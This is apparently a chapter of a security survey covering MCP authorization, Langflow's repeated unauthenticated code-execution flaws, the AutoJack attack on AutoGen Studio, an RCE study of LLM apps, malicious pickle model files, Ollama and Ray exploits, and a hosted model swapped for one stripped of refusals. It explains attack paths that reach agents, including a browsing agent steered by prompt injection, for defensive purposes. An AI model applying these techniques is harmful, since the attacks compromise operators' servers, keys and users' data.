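Authorization remains optional in MCP, as it was in the June 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Servers that use authorization over the web should follow the MCP authorization specification. Local servers that communicate through stdio should not follow it, and should instead take credentials from their environment, meaning the settings they receive when they start. Such a server has whatever authority those credentials carry. If a developer supplies a key to an entire company account, no consent screen will limit the server's access.

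The authorization pages of the MCP specification contain many binding security requirements, including the check on each token's destination, so Syed's claim in a draft that the specification has none is too broad. But a developer can avoid all of these requirements by leaving authorization out.

### Why a server must not pass a token along

Many MCP servers connect the user to another service. Priya's assistant, for example, might call an MCP server that calls the file store. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that such a chain may cross several systems and organisations, and each connection needs its own authorization.

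The easiest design is token pass-through, in which the MCP server accepts a token meant for the file store and forwards it unchanged. This preserves Priya's limit of three folders, which may be why developers find it attractive. However, the MCP server doesn't check that the token was issued for it, so an attacker who stole a token from one service could use it at another. The file store's logs might also show the wrong program as the source of the requests, and anyone holding the token could bypass the MCP server's limits and records by going directly to the file store.

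Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids token pass-through. The MCP server must accept only tokens issued for itself and must use a separate token for the file store. The rule does not specify whose permissions the separate token should carry. The MCP server could therefore comply while using its own service account, which would again let its tool read 300 folders.

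A better method is token exchange. The MCP server presents Priya's token to an authorization server and receives a new one, valid at the file store, that still represents Priya. The tool can then read only her three folders. Bishop Fox recommends replacing pass-through with either token exchange or a service credential, but only token exchange keeps the user's access limits at the next service.

*OAuth in MCP* (2026), a May post on the personal blog tianpan.co, reported an open request for MCP to support this kind of exchange explicitly and said companies were "currently improvising" it. The July specification requires a separate token, but its core rules still leave the server's developer to work out how to get one on the user's behalf.

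MCP servers that connect applications to an outside service can also become confused deputies during login. Some use the same client ID with the outside service for every application. Once a user has approved that ID, the outside service may skip its consent screen the next time. An attacker can register a new application with the MCP server and send the user a link that starts another login. If the consent screen is skipped, the attacker receives the access granted by that login. The MCP server must therefore ask for consent separately for each application before it contacts the outside service.

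### Why older servers lag behind

Dhamsania argues that any server from MCP's first year probably relies on assumptions that the specification has since dropped. A new version of the specification does not change software that is already running, and developers have little reason to rewrite a working server when authorization is optional. The number of servers and applications to update also keeps growing. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP libraries, four times as many as at the start of the year, though downloads do not measure how many are in use.

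Some protections work only if several parties update. For example, the rule that a token is valid for only one server depends on the authorization server supporting that restriction, and the company that runs the MCP server may not control the authorization server.

The July 2026 version's check on login responses has the same difficulty. An attacker who controls one authorization server may try to trick an application into sending that server a code issued by another. To prevent this, the application must compare the issuer's name in the response, if present, with the name it expected. But the specification only encourages authorization servers to include the name, and if a server neither includes it nor advertises that it does, the application accepts the response. Rejecting such responses would be safer but would cut off older servers. According to the specification, a later version will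 probably make the name compulsory.

The official libraries can help by implementing these rules once for many developers, but a mistake in a library can affect all the applications that use it. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports a flaw in the Python library that let a malicious server redirect the login exchange. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fix it, but developers still have to install one of them in each application.

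Servers that had adopted OAuth were often faulty even before the latest changes. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (May 2026) tested 119 of them and found at least one flaw in each. The researchers obtained nine CVE numbers. They included only servers they were able to test, so the result may not hold for all servers with OAuth, and a single flaw does not necessarily give an attacker access. Still, finding flaws in all 119 suggests that the rules are hard to implement correctly.

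*Exposed by Design* (2026), an audit from August, found that 380 of 414 internet-facing servers lacked OAuth. Some of these required no login, while others used a fixed token or key. A fixed token can keep strangers out if it is secret and hard to guess. But if all of a company's employees share it, the server cannot tell Priya from a colleague, and so cannot limit her to three folders.

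## Frameworks that let strangers in without the model

An MCP server without a login lets strangers use its tools. The same fault in a framework's own web interface has worse results, because developers use the interface to write code, add tool servers and store keys. An attacker can exploit the fault with an ordinary web request and doesn't need to trick a model.

Two kinds of check should prevent unauthorized access. Authentication establishes who is making a request, usually from a password or token, and authorization determines what that person may do. At Priya's company, the login service authenticates her, and the file store authorizes her to read three folders. Either check can fail without the other. For example, a server might require everyone to log in but then let any user open everyone's work. But a server that skips authentication can't tell its visitors apart, so it has to give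 them all the same rights. Langflow, a popular framework, gave unauthenticated visitors administrator rights.

### Programs built for one person's computer

Many of these frameworks began as programs that a developer runs on a laptop. A password seems pointless when nobody else can connect.

A computer can reach itself at the address 127.0.0.1, known as localhost. A program that listens only on localhost accepts connections only from programs on the same machine, so its developers may assume that every request comes from the machine's owner.

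The assumption fails when someone moves the program to a cloud server, or sets it to listen on all the machine's addresses so that colleagues can use it. The program still gives every visitor the owner's rights, but visitors may now include anyone on the internet. Some programs listen on all addresses by default, and *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) lists this among the common faults of MCP servers.

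A program that accepts connections only from the laptop it runs on can still be attacked through the owner's web browser, because a script on a web page can make the browser send requests to localhost. Browsers attach the page's origin, meaning the website it came from, to many requests, but the local program has to check the origin and reject requests from those it doesn't trust. Browsers also normally stop a script from reading a reply from another site unless that site allows it, but the request may already have changed something. GPT Researcher was exposed in this way, and a web page could attack its users by triggering a launch command.

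### The code checker that ran the code

Langflow is an open-source program for building agents and workflows from visual components. Some components contain user-written Python, and Langflow has an endpoint (a web address that accepts requests from programs) for checking this code.

The endpoint checked the code by passing it to Python's exec function. This may have looked safe for code that only defines a function, because Python doesn't run a function's body until something calls it. However, Python does run some of the text around the body. Take this harmless definition:

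`def forecast(days=count_days()):`

Python calls count_days as soon as it reads the line, to work out the default value for days. It also runs decorators, which wrap one function in another, and usually annotations, which describe the types of a function's inputs. An attacker could put code in any of these places, and Langflow would run it during the check.

Before version 1.3.0, the Langflow endpoint did not require a login. According to Recorded Future's *Langflow*, anyone could exploit this flaw, CVE-2025-3248, over the network with a specially written request. On 5 May 2025, CISA added it to its catalogue of known exploited flaws. In SC Media's *Critical 9.8 Langflow RCE bug added to CISA vulnerability list*, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys reports that attackers had already used it to install cryptocurrency miners and open reverse shells, which are connections from the victim's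 machine that let the attacker run commands on it. Trent writes that ransomware campaigns also used the flaw, but GCVE's copy of CISA's entry lists ransomware use as "Unknown".

The repair put the endpoint behind a login and left the checker much as it was. Intruder's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026), an entry in a security company's vulnerability tracker, reproduces the official description of the remaining flaw. In every version up to 1.10.0, any logged-in user could submit Python to the endpoint and have exec run it with all the permissions of the Langflow server, so the server's safety depended on how hard it was to log in. The checker could have found syntax errors without running the code, by parsing it into a syntax tree as Semantic Kernel did with its search filters.

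### A superuser session for anyone who asked

Langflow has an automatic login setting, LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN, which was on by default. It logs in every visitor without a password as a superuser, with full administrative rights. According to a comment in Langflow's code, the setting "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments".

IBM, which handles vulnerability reports for Langflow, described the consequences in two bulletins on 2 July 2026. IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) on the login endpoint covers CVE-2026-9103. Anyone who could reach the server could request a superuser token from this endpoint without credentials, and the token lasted 365 days. IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) on CVE-2026-9198 describes a combined attack, in which an attacker would request a token and then use it to submit Python to the old code checker. This attack worked on default installations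 of versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, and IBM scored it 9.8.

This attack was almost the same as the one in 2025. The checker ran the same parts of a function definition, and the attacker needed only one extra request to get past the login that was supposed to protect it.

Langflow's default settings also let any website send it requests with the user's credentials and read the replies. IBM warned that a website could therefore steal a token from someone who merely visited it. Even if strangers could not reach a copy of Langflow directly, a web page might still obtain its superuser token.

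Langflow had an earlier flaw in how it checked where requests came from. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026) covers this flaw, CVE-2025-34291, which could let an attacker without an account take over the whole system. Langflow released updates for it in December 2025, and attackers were exploiting it by the end of May 2026. The loose settings described in IBM's July bulletin suggest that the December fix was too narrow, at least for installations that kept the defaults.

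Attackers also began using the July flaws quickly. According to SecurityWeek, someone published demonstration code for the combined attack about a week after its disclosure, which SecurityWeek dates to 17 July. IBM's bulletin gives its own first publication date as 2 July, but the CVE record for the code checker appeared on 17 July. CISA added the attack to its catalogue on 4 August. The entry, as reproduced by NIST, the US standards institute, gave agencies until 7 August to act, which was three days compared with three weeks for the 2025 flaw.

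### Tool servers as another entrance

Langflow also ran visitors' input outside the code checker. In the launch-command flaw that OX Security reported in April 2026, Langflow ran a command from a tool-server configuration that an outsider could submit without an account. At the time, 915 Langflow instances were visible online, though some may have had automatic login turned off or another barrier in place.

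Langflow also had a rule meant to let only the local machine create these configurations. The *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory* from AhnLab, a South Korean security company, lists a bypass, CVE-2026-9077, and advises users to install version 1.11.0 or later. IBM's *Security Bulletin* on Langflow's MCP features describes weaknesses in how Langflow validated commands, enforced logins and determined which requests to trust.

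The 1.11 series had another fault, in how Langflow offers its workflows, called flows, to other applications as tools over MCP. Each project has a setting for how callers must identify themselves, and the default was "none". IBM's *Security Bulletin* of 21 August describes an authentication function that left this default out of the list of settings that required a key. If the MCP Composer feature was on, Langflow treated a caller with no credentials as the system superuser on two types of connection.

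The identity that the software assigned to anonymous callers made this much worse. It could have rejected their requests or given them guest rights instead. IBM called the flaw "an incomplete fix of a prior remediation". Version 1.11.2 repaired it.

### The October bulletin

On 28 October 2026, IBM published another bulletin, on two critical flaws that attackers can exploit without an account. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) quotes its main points. CVE-2026-93680 lets an attacker bypass authentication, and CVE-2026-110186 lets an attacker run code. Both have a score of 9.8 and affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8.

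IBM attributed one of the bulletin's flaws to "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control". The Hacker News does not match this description to a CVE number, but Trent identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-93680, and the description fits that CVE's official type, improper authentication. According to Trent, earlier fixes had shortened the life of the login token, but Langflow still issued one to anonymous visitors, so a request to the automatic login endpoint returned a full superuser session. Trent does not say which release shortened the token's life, but it was most likely version 1.10.1, given the 365-day token in IBM's July bulletin.

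Shortening a token's lifetime helps when someone steals a token and keeps it for later, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can request a new one whenever the old one expires. The code-execution attack also needs a session for only a few seconds.

IBM described the code-running flaw as "exploitable through model context protocol tool enumeration", meaning that exploiting it involves asking Langflow for a list of its tools. In Trent's fuller account, an attacker with a superuser session lists the tools, finds those that create and run flows, and uses them to build a flow with a custom Python component, which Langflow then runs. This is plausible, since custom components are a normal feature, but it goes further than IBM's quoted wording, which would also fit a flaw in which listing the tools is enough to run the code.

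A public module for Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing and attacking systems, carries out part of the attack. It connects to Langflow's MCP endpoint without credentials and lists the tools, but does not run any code. Its author tested it on version 1.8.4 with automatic login on, and lists versions 1.5.0 to 1.11.4 as affected, a narrower range than IBM's. IBM offers no workaround and has not said whether a server with automatic login turned off is safe, so administrators can't rely on changing that setting in an old version.

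As of 30 October, neither critical flaw was in CISA's catalogue, which already listed six other Langflow flaws. Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, likewise knew of no attacks in early November. But the catalogue can lag behind attacks. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported attacks on another flaw, CVE-2026-0768, on 1 September. The Hacker News gives the July attack as the most recent Langflow addition, so CISA had apparently still not listed CVE-2026-0768 two months later.

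Version 1.13.0, released on 22 October, fixes the flaws and turns automatic login off by default. Version 1.12.8, released the same day, still has them. People who relied on automatic login have to prepare their account for a password before they upgrade, or they may be locked out. Langflow warns them not to reinstall the program to get back in, because this can permanently delete their flows. Cornelißen advises anyone whose server was open to the internet to replace the keys stored on it, since upgrading does not cancel a key that someone has already copied.

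### Why each repair left a way in

| Published | Flaw | What the attacker needed | Repaired in |
|---|---|---|---|
| By May 2025 | CVE-2025-3248, code checker | Network access | 1.3.0 |
| July 2026 | CVE-2026-9198, automatic login and code checker | Network access, with automatic login on | 1.10.1 |
| July 2026 | CVE-2026-13448, public flows | Network access | 1.10.2 |
| August 2026 | CVE-2026-18891, MCP login | Network access, with MCP Composer on | 1.11.2 |
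| October 2026 | CVE-2026-93680 and CVE-2026-110186 | Network access; IBM has not said whether automatic login must be on | 1.13.0 |
| December 2026 | CVE-2026-127067, file storage | An account | 1.13.1 |

Most of the attacks in the table combine a way to be accepted as a user with a feature that runs code. Langflow's developers tended to fix whichever of the two the latest report had described. In 2025 they required a login for the code checker, but automatic login supplied one. When they later shortened the token, the endpoint that issued it stayed open. Each change was sensible and would have stopped or hindered the exact attack reported, but it left in place the condition that the next attack used.

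Langflow also had several routes to the same function, and a check on one did not cover the others. The August bulletin describes how Langflow replaced some older endpoints for building flows with a newer one that checked whether the user owned the flow. The older endpoints still worked and had no such authorization check, so any logged-in user could run another user's private flow and read values stored in it. A check inside the function that builds the flow, which all the endpoints call, would have covered every route.

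The public-flow endpoint had a different problem, because it is meant to let strangers run flows that their owners have shared. Langflow tried to keep strangers from running code by refusing flows that contained certain components, but IBM found in July that its blocklist left out several agents that can execute code. Semantic Kernel's blocklist of Python names had the same problem.

Version 1.13.0 looks like a better repair than earlier versions because it changes the default that several of the attacks relied on. On 3 December, however, IBM disclosed another flaw in all versions up to 1.13.0 that allowed the storage areas for users and flows to overlap. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026), an attacker could use it to read or alter data, and version 1.13.1 keeps the areas apart. The attacker needs an account, which is a higher barrier than most of the earlier flaws presented.

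### A web page that reached a local control service

The worst attacks on Langflow came from strangers who could connect to the server. In AutoJack, which Microsoft disclosed in June 2026, the victim's own agent gave the attacker's web page access to a service that strangers could not reach directly.

The service was AutoGen Studio, an interface for trying out agents built with AutoGen, a framework from Microsoft Research. A development version could connect agents to MCP servers, and it had a local control service that started those servers. Microsoft's researchers ran it on a computer together with a small agent that summarised web pages, then gave the agent the address of a malicious page. The attack went as follows:

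1. The agent opened the page in a browser that it controlled, and the browser ran the page's script.
2. The script opened a WebSocket, a connection that stays open in both directions, to AutoGen Studio on localhost.
3. AutoGen Studio accepted the connection without a login.
4. It read a launch command from the connection request and ran it under the developer's account.

The researchers' command opened the calculator. The attack did not require a hidden instruction to the model, since the user had asked for that page and its script then triggered the command. An attacker could also use prompt injection to send an agent to the page, for example with a comment on a legitimate news site. But a filter that looks for injected instructions would not flag the script, and Microsoft acknowledges that its product for detecting prompt injection does not intercept it.

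AutoGen Studio had a login system that supported several login services, but the code that enforced logins skipped all the MCP addresses. The developers had intended the WebSocket code to do its own check, but nobody wrote one. A developer who switched on GitHub logins would have protected the rest of the application but left the MCP addresses open, probably without knowing it.

The other protection was a list of permitted origins, which contained only addresses on the local machine. Microsoft argues that it failed because an agent's browser runs on that machine and so counts as local. This explanation is incomplete, because a browser normally reports the website a page came from, wherever the browser is running, so a page from an outside site should have failed the check. The demonstration still worked, which suggests either that AutoGen Studio did not apply the list properly or that the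 test page had an address the list allowed. The failure is easier to explain for an agent that can run its own network code, because such code can report any origin.

In the repaired version, the WebSocket no longer takes a launch command from the connection request. The application first sends the command in a separate request, AutoGen Studio stores it under a random identifier, and the WebSocket accepts only stored identifiers. Requests to the MCP addresses now also go through the normal login system. This helps only developers who have chosen a login service, because AutoGen Studio can also run without one.

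### Which releases of AutoGen Studio were affected

The flaw probably exposed few people, although accounts differ on the details. Microsoft says the vulnerable code never appeared in a release on the Python Package Index (PyPI), where most people get Python software. Its researchers downloaded version 0.4.2.2, then the current release, and searched all 55 of its Python files without finding the MCP service. By this account, the flaw affected only people who built AutoGen Studio from its main GitHub branch after the developers added the service and before they fixed it in commit b047730.

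OffSeq's *AutoJack*, an entry on a threat-tracking site, also describes 0.4.2.2 as safe but names two affected pre-releases, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2. Microsoft would not have found these because it searched only the stable release. Its post does refer to the faulty login code "in the version on PyPI", which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion. Python's installer skips pre-releases unless the user asks for one, so an ordinary installation would have been safe by either account. Anyone who installed one of the two pre-releases should go back to 0.4.2.2 or build from the repaired source.

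### Defaults, local trust and code by design

Langflow and AutoGen Studio were both meant to let users run code. Langflow users write Python components and AutoGen Studio users start tool servers, so the developers could not just delete the functions that attackers used. They could only restrict access, which they did partly by assuming that a local visitor must be the owner.

A local program can easily test that idea by creating a random key when it starts, showing it to the person at the keyboard and requiring it with every request. Other web pages in the same browser would not have the key, nor would a page that an agent had opened. Langflow required a token for its code checker after 2025, but it issued one to anyone who requested it, so the token proved nothing about the visitor.

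Both products also came with warnings. A comment in Langflow described automatic login as for development only, and AutoGen Studio's documentation describes it as a research prototype. Only people who look for such warnings will see them, though it is fair to expect people to read them before putting a prototype on the internet. Langflow's warning also contradicted its default setting, and an AutoGen Studio user could have followed the advice to keep the program on a local machine and still been vulnerable to AutoJack.

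The best argument for leaving the login off by default is that a new user can try the program within a minute. But the default is harder to change once people rely on it. When Langflow changed its default, the Langflow team had to tell existing users how to avoid locking themselves out, and some will have put off upgrading for that reason. Requiring a password from the first version would have delayed each new user by a few seconds.

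Microsoft also recommends running a browsing agent under a different account from the developer's, or in a container or virtual machine. If the agent has its own virtual machine, localhost refers to that machine, so a page the agent opens can't use localhost to reach the developer's control service.

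## What an attacker gains: model files and user assets

Code that an attacker runs through any of these flaws normally has the permissions of the vulnerable program, so the attacker's gain depends on what that program can read, change and connect to. A virtual machine set aside for a browsing agent may hold nothing worth taking, but a server that runs a company's own model may hold the weights, the customers' files and the keys to several paid services.

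### Seventeen of 51 applications

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) measured how often such flaws gave control of applications that were already online. At the time, these applications typically used models such as GPT-3.5. Newer models would probably refuse some of the prompts that worked then.

The researchers first ran their program, LLMSmith, on 11 frameworks. It works backwards through a framework's source code from a sink, such as Python's exec function, to find which public functions can lead there. They checked the results by hand and found 20 flaws. Nineteen let an attacker run code, and one let an attacker read and write files. Every framework had at least one flaw except Auto-GPT, which ran generated code in a container, though other researchers had already found a way out of that container.

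An attacker could trigger 17 of the flaws with a prompt. Two others involved loading a malicious file, and the last was in Langflow's code-checking endpoint, which attackers went on to exploit in 2025. *LLM4Shell*, Liu and Li's slides for the Black Hat Asia security conference, gave an earlier count of 15 flaws in eight frameworks. The slides report the same application results as the study, so they do not confirm it independently.

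To find applications to attack, the researchers searched GitHub for six of the flawed functions and found 453 repositories. They collected web addresses from the repositories' descriptions and discarded applications that were broken, were open only to testers or did not contain the flawed functions. This left 24 applications whose source code they could read. They then searched two online directories and social networks for similar products, using keywords from the descriptions such as "csv" and "data analysis". They found 136 and kept 27, discarding those that did not work, cost money or had a complicated registration.

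The researchers also had to check whether an application could run code, because a model can output a plausible result without running any. They asked for results such as the hash of a random string, a long number that a model has almost no chance of guessing. Twenty applications passed this test. The table shows the results for all 51.

| Result | Source code available | Source code unavailable |
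|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 14 | 3 |
| Application crashed or malfunctioned | 7 | 6 |
| Application could not run code | 1 | 9 |
| Application restricted what users could type | 1 | 2 |
| Application isolated the generated code | 0 | 2 |
| Other or unknown reason | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 24 | 27 |

One of the 17 successful attacks was an SQL injection, and the other 16 ran the researchers' code. In 14 of those 16 applications, the researchers could open a reverse shell and so keep control of the server. In four of the 14, they also gained access to root, the administrator account on Linux. Two of the four were already running as root, and the other two had misconfigured file permissions that let an ordinary account become root.

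The researchers successfully attacked 17 of the 51 applications they tested. This does not necessarily mean that a third of all AI applications are vulnerable, because the researchers chose applications likely to have the flaws. But 23 of the 34 failures came from applications that malfunctioned or could not run code, and the attacks succeeded on 17 of the other 28. Only two applications resisted because they isolated the generated code, by running it in the visitor's browser instead of on the server.

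Liu and colleagues attribute the lower success rate among the applications without source code to the difficulty of attacking a program they could not read. How they selected the applications probably mattered too. They had confirmed that the 24 with source code used a flawed function, but for most of the 27 without it they had to guess from the descriptions, and nine of those turned out to be unable to run code.

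Most of the applications kept their OpenAI key in an environment variable on the server, where an attacker's code could read it. To study the harm to other users safely, the researchers attacked copies of applications installed on their own machines. In one test, they changed the main program file so that the application answered "I don't know!" instead of describing a user's data. In another, the altered program secretly sent the attacker any API key that a user entered, and otherwise worked as usual. Changing the program affects everyone who uses it afterwards, while a jailbreak affects only the conversation in which someone types it.

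### Copying, deleting and altering a model

Model files are at risk on machines that run or train models themselves. Besides the finished weights, these machines may hold checkpoints (copies saved during training) and adapters (small files that store the changes from fine-tuning). An application that uses a model on OpenAI's servers does not store the weights, so an attacker who breaks into it cannot copy the model, but can steal its API key and run up its bill.

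| Outcome | Access the attacker needs | What limits the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | Read access, and a way to send the files out | The weights may already be public |
| Deleting or encrypting them | Write access to the files or their folder | A backup that the attacker cannot reach |
| Altering weights or configuration | Write access, or control over which file the server loads | A comparison with a trusted copy |
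| Planting a file that runs code | Write access to a place from which someone loads models | A loader that cannot run code from the file |

Copying is the hardest of these to prevent through permissions, because the program that runs a model has to read its weights. A document search tool does not need the weights, so an operator can run it under a separate account that cannot read the model folder. File size gives little protection. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB, which an attacker can send over a one-gigabit connection in under 20 minutes. An adapter is much smaller and may contain most of what distinguishes a company's model from a public one.

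An attacker needs write access to delete or encrypt model files, and a server that only answers questions can run without it. A training program has to save new checkpoints, so an attacker who takes it over can usually overwrite the old ones. On Linux, permission to delete a file comes from the folder that contains it, so making the weight files read-only does not prevent their deletion. A company can download a public model again, but without a backup it may have to repeat months of its own training.

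Alteration can be harder to notice than deletion, because the service keeps working. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports a case at Prime Intellect, a company that sells access to open models. From 8 to 10 November 2026, its DeepSeek V4.1 Flash service ran a substitute model that someone had modified to stop refusing harmful requests. In Prime Intellect's tests on HarmBench, a collection of such requests, the original refused 198 of 240 and the substitute refused none. On StrongREJECT, a similar collection, refusals fell from 304 of 313 to two.

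The substitute model scored the same as the original on tests of science knowledge and tool use, so a customer who tested only its abilities would have found nothing wrong. OpenRouter, which passed customers' requests to the service, told them that the attacker had administrative access. Prime Intellect has not explained how the attacker got that access, so the case is evidence of what tampering can do but not of how a framework flaw might lead to it. The company found no sign that prompts or replies had left its machines.

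An attacker may be able to alter every reply by changing a few lines of text in the message template or system prompt, without touching the model's weights. The template, which arranges the developer's and user's messages, can be part of the configuration stored with the model, and an application usually keeps its system prompt in a file or database. Liu and colleagues did not even need access to the model, because they replaced an application's answers in its program file.

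### How a model file can run code

An attacker can spread from one machine to another by planting a malicious model file. The attacker needs write access only to where the file is stored, such as a company's shared folder or an account on a public model hub. When someone loads the file, the code in it runs on their machine with their permissions.

This is possible when loading a file involves deserialization, which rebuilds program objects from stored bytes. Python's standard format for storing such objects is pickle, and PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, adopted it for model files.

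A pickle file is more like a list of assembly instructions than a table of numbers. Some of the instructions name a Python function and supply its arguments, which is useful for rebuilding complicated objects. An attack proceeds in four steps:

1. The attacker makes a file with an instruction that names a function for starting programs instead of one for rebuilding part of a model.
2. The victim downloads the file and opens it with an ordinary loading function.
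3. The loader carries out the instructions in order. When it reaches the attacker's instruction, it calls the named function.
4. The loader finishes and returns an object. The attacker may have included a working model, in which case the victim sees nothing unusual.

By the time the application checks in step 4 that it has received a proper model, the attacker's code has already run in step 3. The Transformers flaw, CVE-2024-11394, follows this pattern with model files from Trax, another machine-learning library. Ma and colleagues put CVE-2024-12029 in the same group. An attacker can exploit it by getting InvokeAI, an image-generation program, to load an untrusted model file.

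Public hubs scan uploads for malicious files, but some malicious models have got past the scans, according to *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025). A scanner that searches for dangerous function names can miss some of them, as Semantic Kernel's blocklist did.

### What a weights-only format leaves open

Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, is safer than pickle because it leaves out the instructions. It stores the name, shape and number type of each array, followed by the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no way to specify a function call, so the attack on pickle files does not work.

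The safetensors format does not check that a file contains the right weights, so a substitute like the one at Prime Intellect would load without any warning. Some models also come with their own Python code for an unusual design, and a user who allows the library to run that code has to trust its author as much as with a pickle file. Switching formats also carries some risk, because someone has to open the old file to convert it. If they use the ordinary pickle loader, they should do so in a sandbox.

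The loader can also have a bug. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, accepts models in the GGUF format, which stores weights together with descriptive data. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) describes a flaw in versions before 0.17.1. An attacker could upload a GGUF file that declared more data than it contained. While converting the model to a more compact form, Ollama would read past the end of the data and copy whatever came next in memory.

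That memory could include API keys, system prompts and the conversations of other people using the server at the time. The copied material became part of the converted model, which the attacker could then have Ollama upload to a registry the attacker controlled. The attack runs no code on the server and needs no login. Cyera, the data-security company that found the flaw, estimates in *Bleeding Llama* (2026) that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet. No real attacks had been reported when Cyera disclosed the flaw, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-7482 in Ollama Exposes 300,000 AI Servers to Memory Leaks*.

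### A model download that overwrote other files

Two years earlier, Ollama had a flaw, CVE-2024-37032, that let an attacker write files. Wiz's *Probllama* explains how the company found it. Ollama can download models from its official registry or a third-party one. The registry first sends a manifest, which lists the model's parts and a digest for each. A digest is a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and Ollama also used it to name the file on disk.

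Ollama did not check that the digest had the form of a fingerprint, so a malicious registry could supply a path to another folder instead, and Ollama would write the file there. Semantic Kernel's download helper had the same flaw, except that the path came from a model's tool call. Wiz could also use a second malicious manifest to make Ollama upload files from the victim's machine.

How much an attacker could do depended on the installation. The standard Linux version accepted connections only from the same machine, but the version packaged for Docker, a system for running programs in containers, listened on all addresses and ran as root. Wiz's researchers overwrote a system file in the Docker version so that the next program to start would also load their code. An attacker who did this to a real server could have read, replaced or deleted every model on it.

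Ollama's developers committed a fix about four hours after receiving the report on 5 May 2024 and released it three days later in version 0.1.34. Wiz's account, published in June, describes a demonstration, not an intrusion. A CISA assessment included in GCVE's *CVE-2024-37032* recorded no exploitation, but CISA made it on 6 June, more than two weeks before the details became public.

The fix did not add a login to Ollama. Wiz found more than 1,000 Ollama servers open to the internet, some with private models not in the official registry. Wiz warned that anyone who can connect to such a server may be able to steal or modify its models through Ollama's normal functions.

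### What else the process can reach

The program that runs a tool usually has access to much more than model files. Developers often put API keys in environment variables to keep them out of the source code. A program normally passes a copy of these variables to any program it starts, so every command a shell tool runs can read the keys. Python code that an application evaluates can read them too.

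On a cloud server, an attacker who controls the process may find more credentials in its home folder or get them from the metadata service. These credentials carry the rights of the machine's cloud identity, which can include access to databases and storage elsewhere. The attacker can also read conversations and uploaded documents, because the application needs to read them. Encrypting them on disk does not help if the attacker controls the program that decrypts them.

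If users have connected an email or chat account, the application needs a token for it. Delegated tokens protect less against an attacker who controls the application's process than against prompt injection. Priya's token limited her assistant to three folders, but a process that serves the whole company handles every user's token. The attacker can collect each token as it arrives and eventually open every folder that any of those users can open.

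The machine itself is also valuable, particularly if it has the graphics processors (GPUs) that models run on. An attacker can use them to mine cryptocurrency, which makes money without finding a buyer for stolen data. An attacker can also use stolen API keys to get computing that is billed to the victim.

### The attacks on Ray clusters

Attackers have taken over many such machines through Ray, an open-source framework developed by Anyscale. Unlike LangChain, which connects models to tools, Ray distributes Python programs across a group of machines, called a cluster, and companies use it to train and run models. Its interface for submitting jobs accepted commands without a login, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run code on the cluster (CVE-2023-48022).

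Anyscale disputes that this is a vulnerability, because Ray is designed to run the code people send it and its documentation tells operators to isolate the cluster from untrusted networks. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* replies that official deployment guides encouraged people to make the dashboard available on all network addresses. Oligo, which sells security software, adds that many scanners ignore disputed flaws, so operators received no warning. Anyscale described the missing authorization as technical debt that it would address in a later version.

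MITRE's *ShadowRay* dates the first campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the affected sectors. OECD's *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks* (2024) classes it as an incident and not merely a hazard, because it had already caused harm. Oligo Security found hundreds of compromised clusters, most of them with cryptocurrency miners or reverse shells. It also found many credentials on them:

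| Found on compromised machines | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI tokens | Use up the company's paid credit |
| Stripe tokens | Take money from its payment account |
| Slack tokens | Read its messages and post new ones |
| Hugging Face tokens | Open private repositories and overwrite models |
| Database passwords | Copy, change or encrypt customer records |
| SSH keys and cloud access | Move to other machines and services |

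The Hugging Face tokens could have connected this campaign to the attack on model files, because an attacker with one of them could replace a company's published model with a malicious file and reach the people who downloaded it. Oligo Security did not report that anyone had done this.

For most of the credentials, the evidence shows only that they were on a machine an attacker controlled, not that the attacker used them. There is better evidence for some other actions, because Ray keeps a history of submitted jobs. That history recorded attackers successfully reading the file of password hashes, which are scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to crack, as well as reverse shells, the oldest from 5 September 2023.

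Oligo valued the machines and computing power that attackers had or might have compromised at almost a billion dollars. This is the estimated value of the computing, not the victims' losses. One of the most expensive GPU machines on Amazon's cloud then cost $858,480 a year to rent, so even part of a cluster was worth taking over.

The attacks continued because operators kept exposing Ray to the internet. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe another campaign, which they discovered for Oligo in November 2025 and believe may have begun in September 2024. The attackers used Ray's own scheduling functions to run their program on every machine in a cluster. To avoid attention, they limited some of their programs to about 60% of the processors and disguised the miners as ordinary system services. They also shut down rival groups' miners.

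This time, besides using victims' computing power, the attackers copied the login details for a company's production database, which gave full administrative access to it. They used some clusters to search for further victims and others to flood websites with traffic. One cluster of thousands of machines would have cost more than $3 million a year to rent. A network drive on another victim's server held a 240 GB compressed archive of source code, models and datasets.

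### Whether anyone has stolen valuable weights this way

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an attacker stealing valuable private weights through a flaw in an AI framework or its tools. The 240 GB archive comes closest. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that it was exposed and that attackers could have stolen private models from some of the other machines, but they do not report seeing anyone copy the files.

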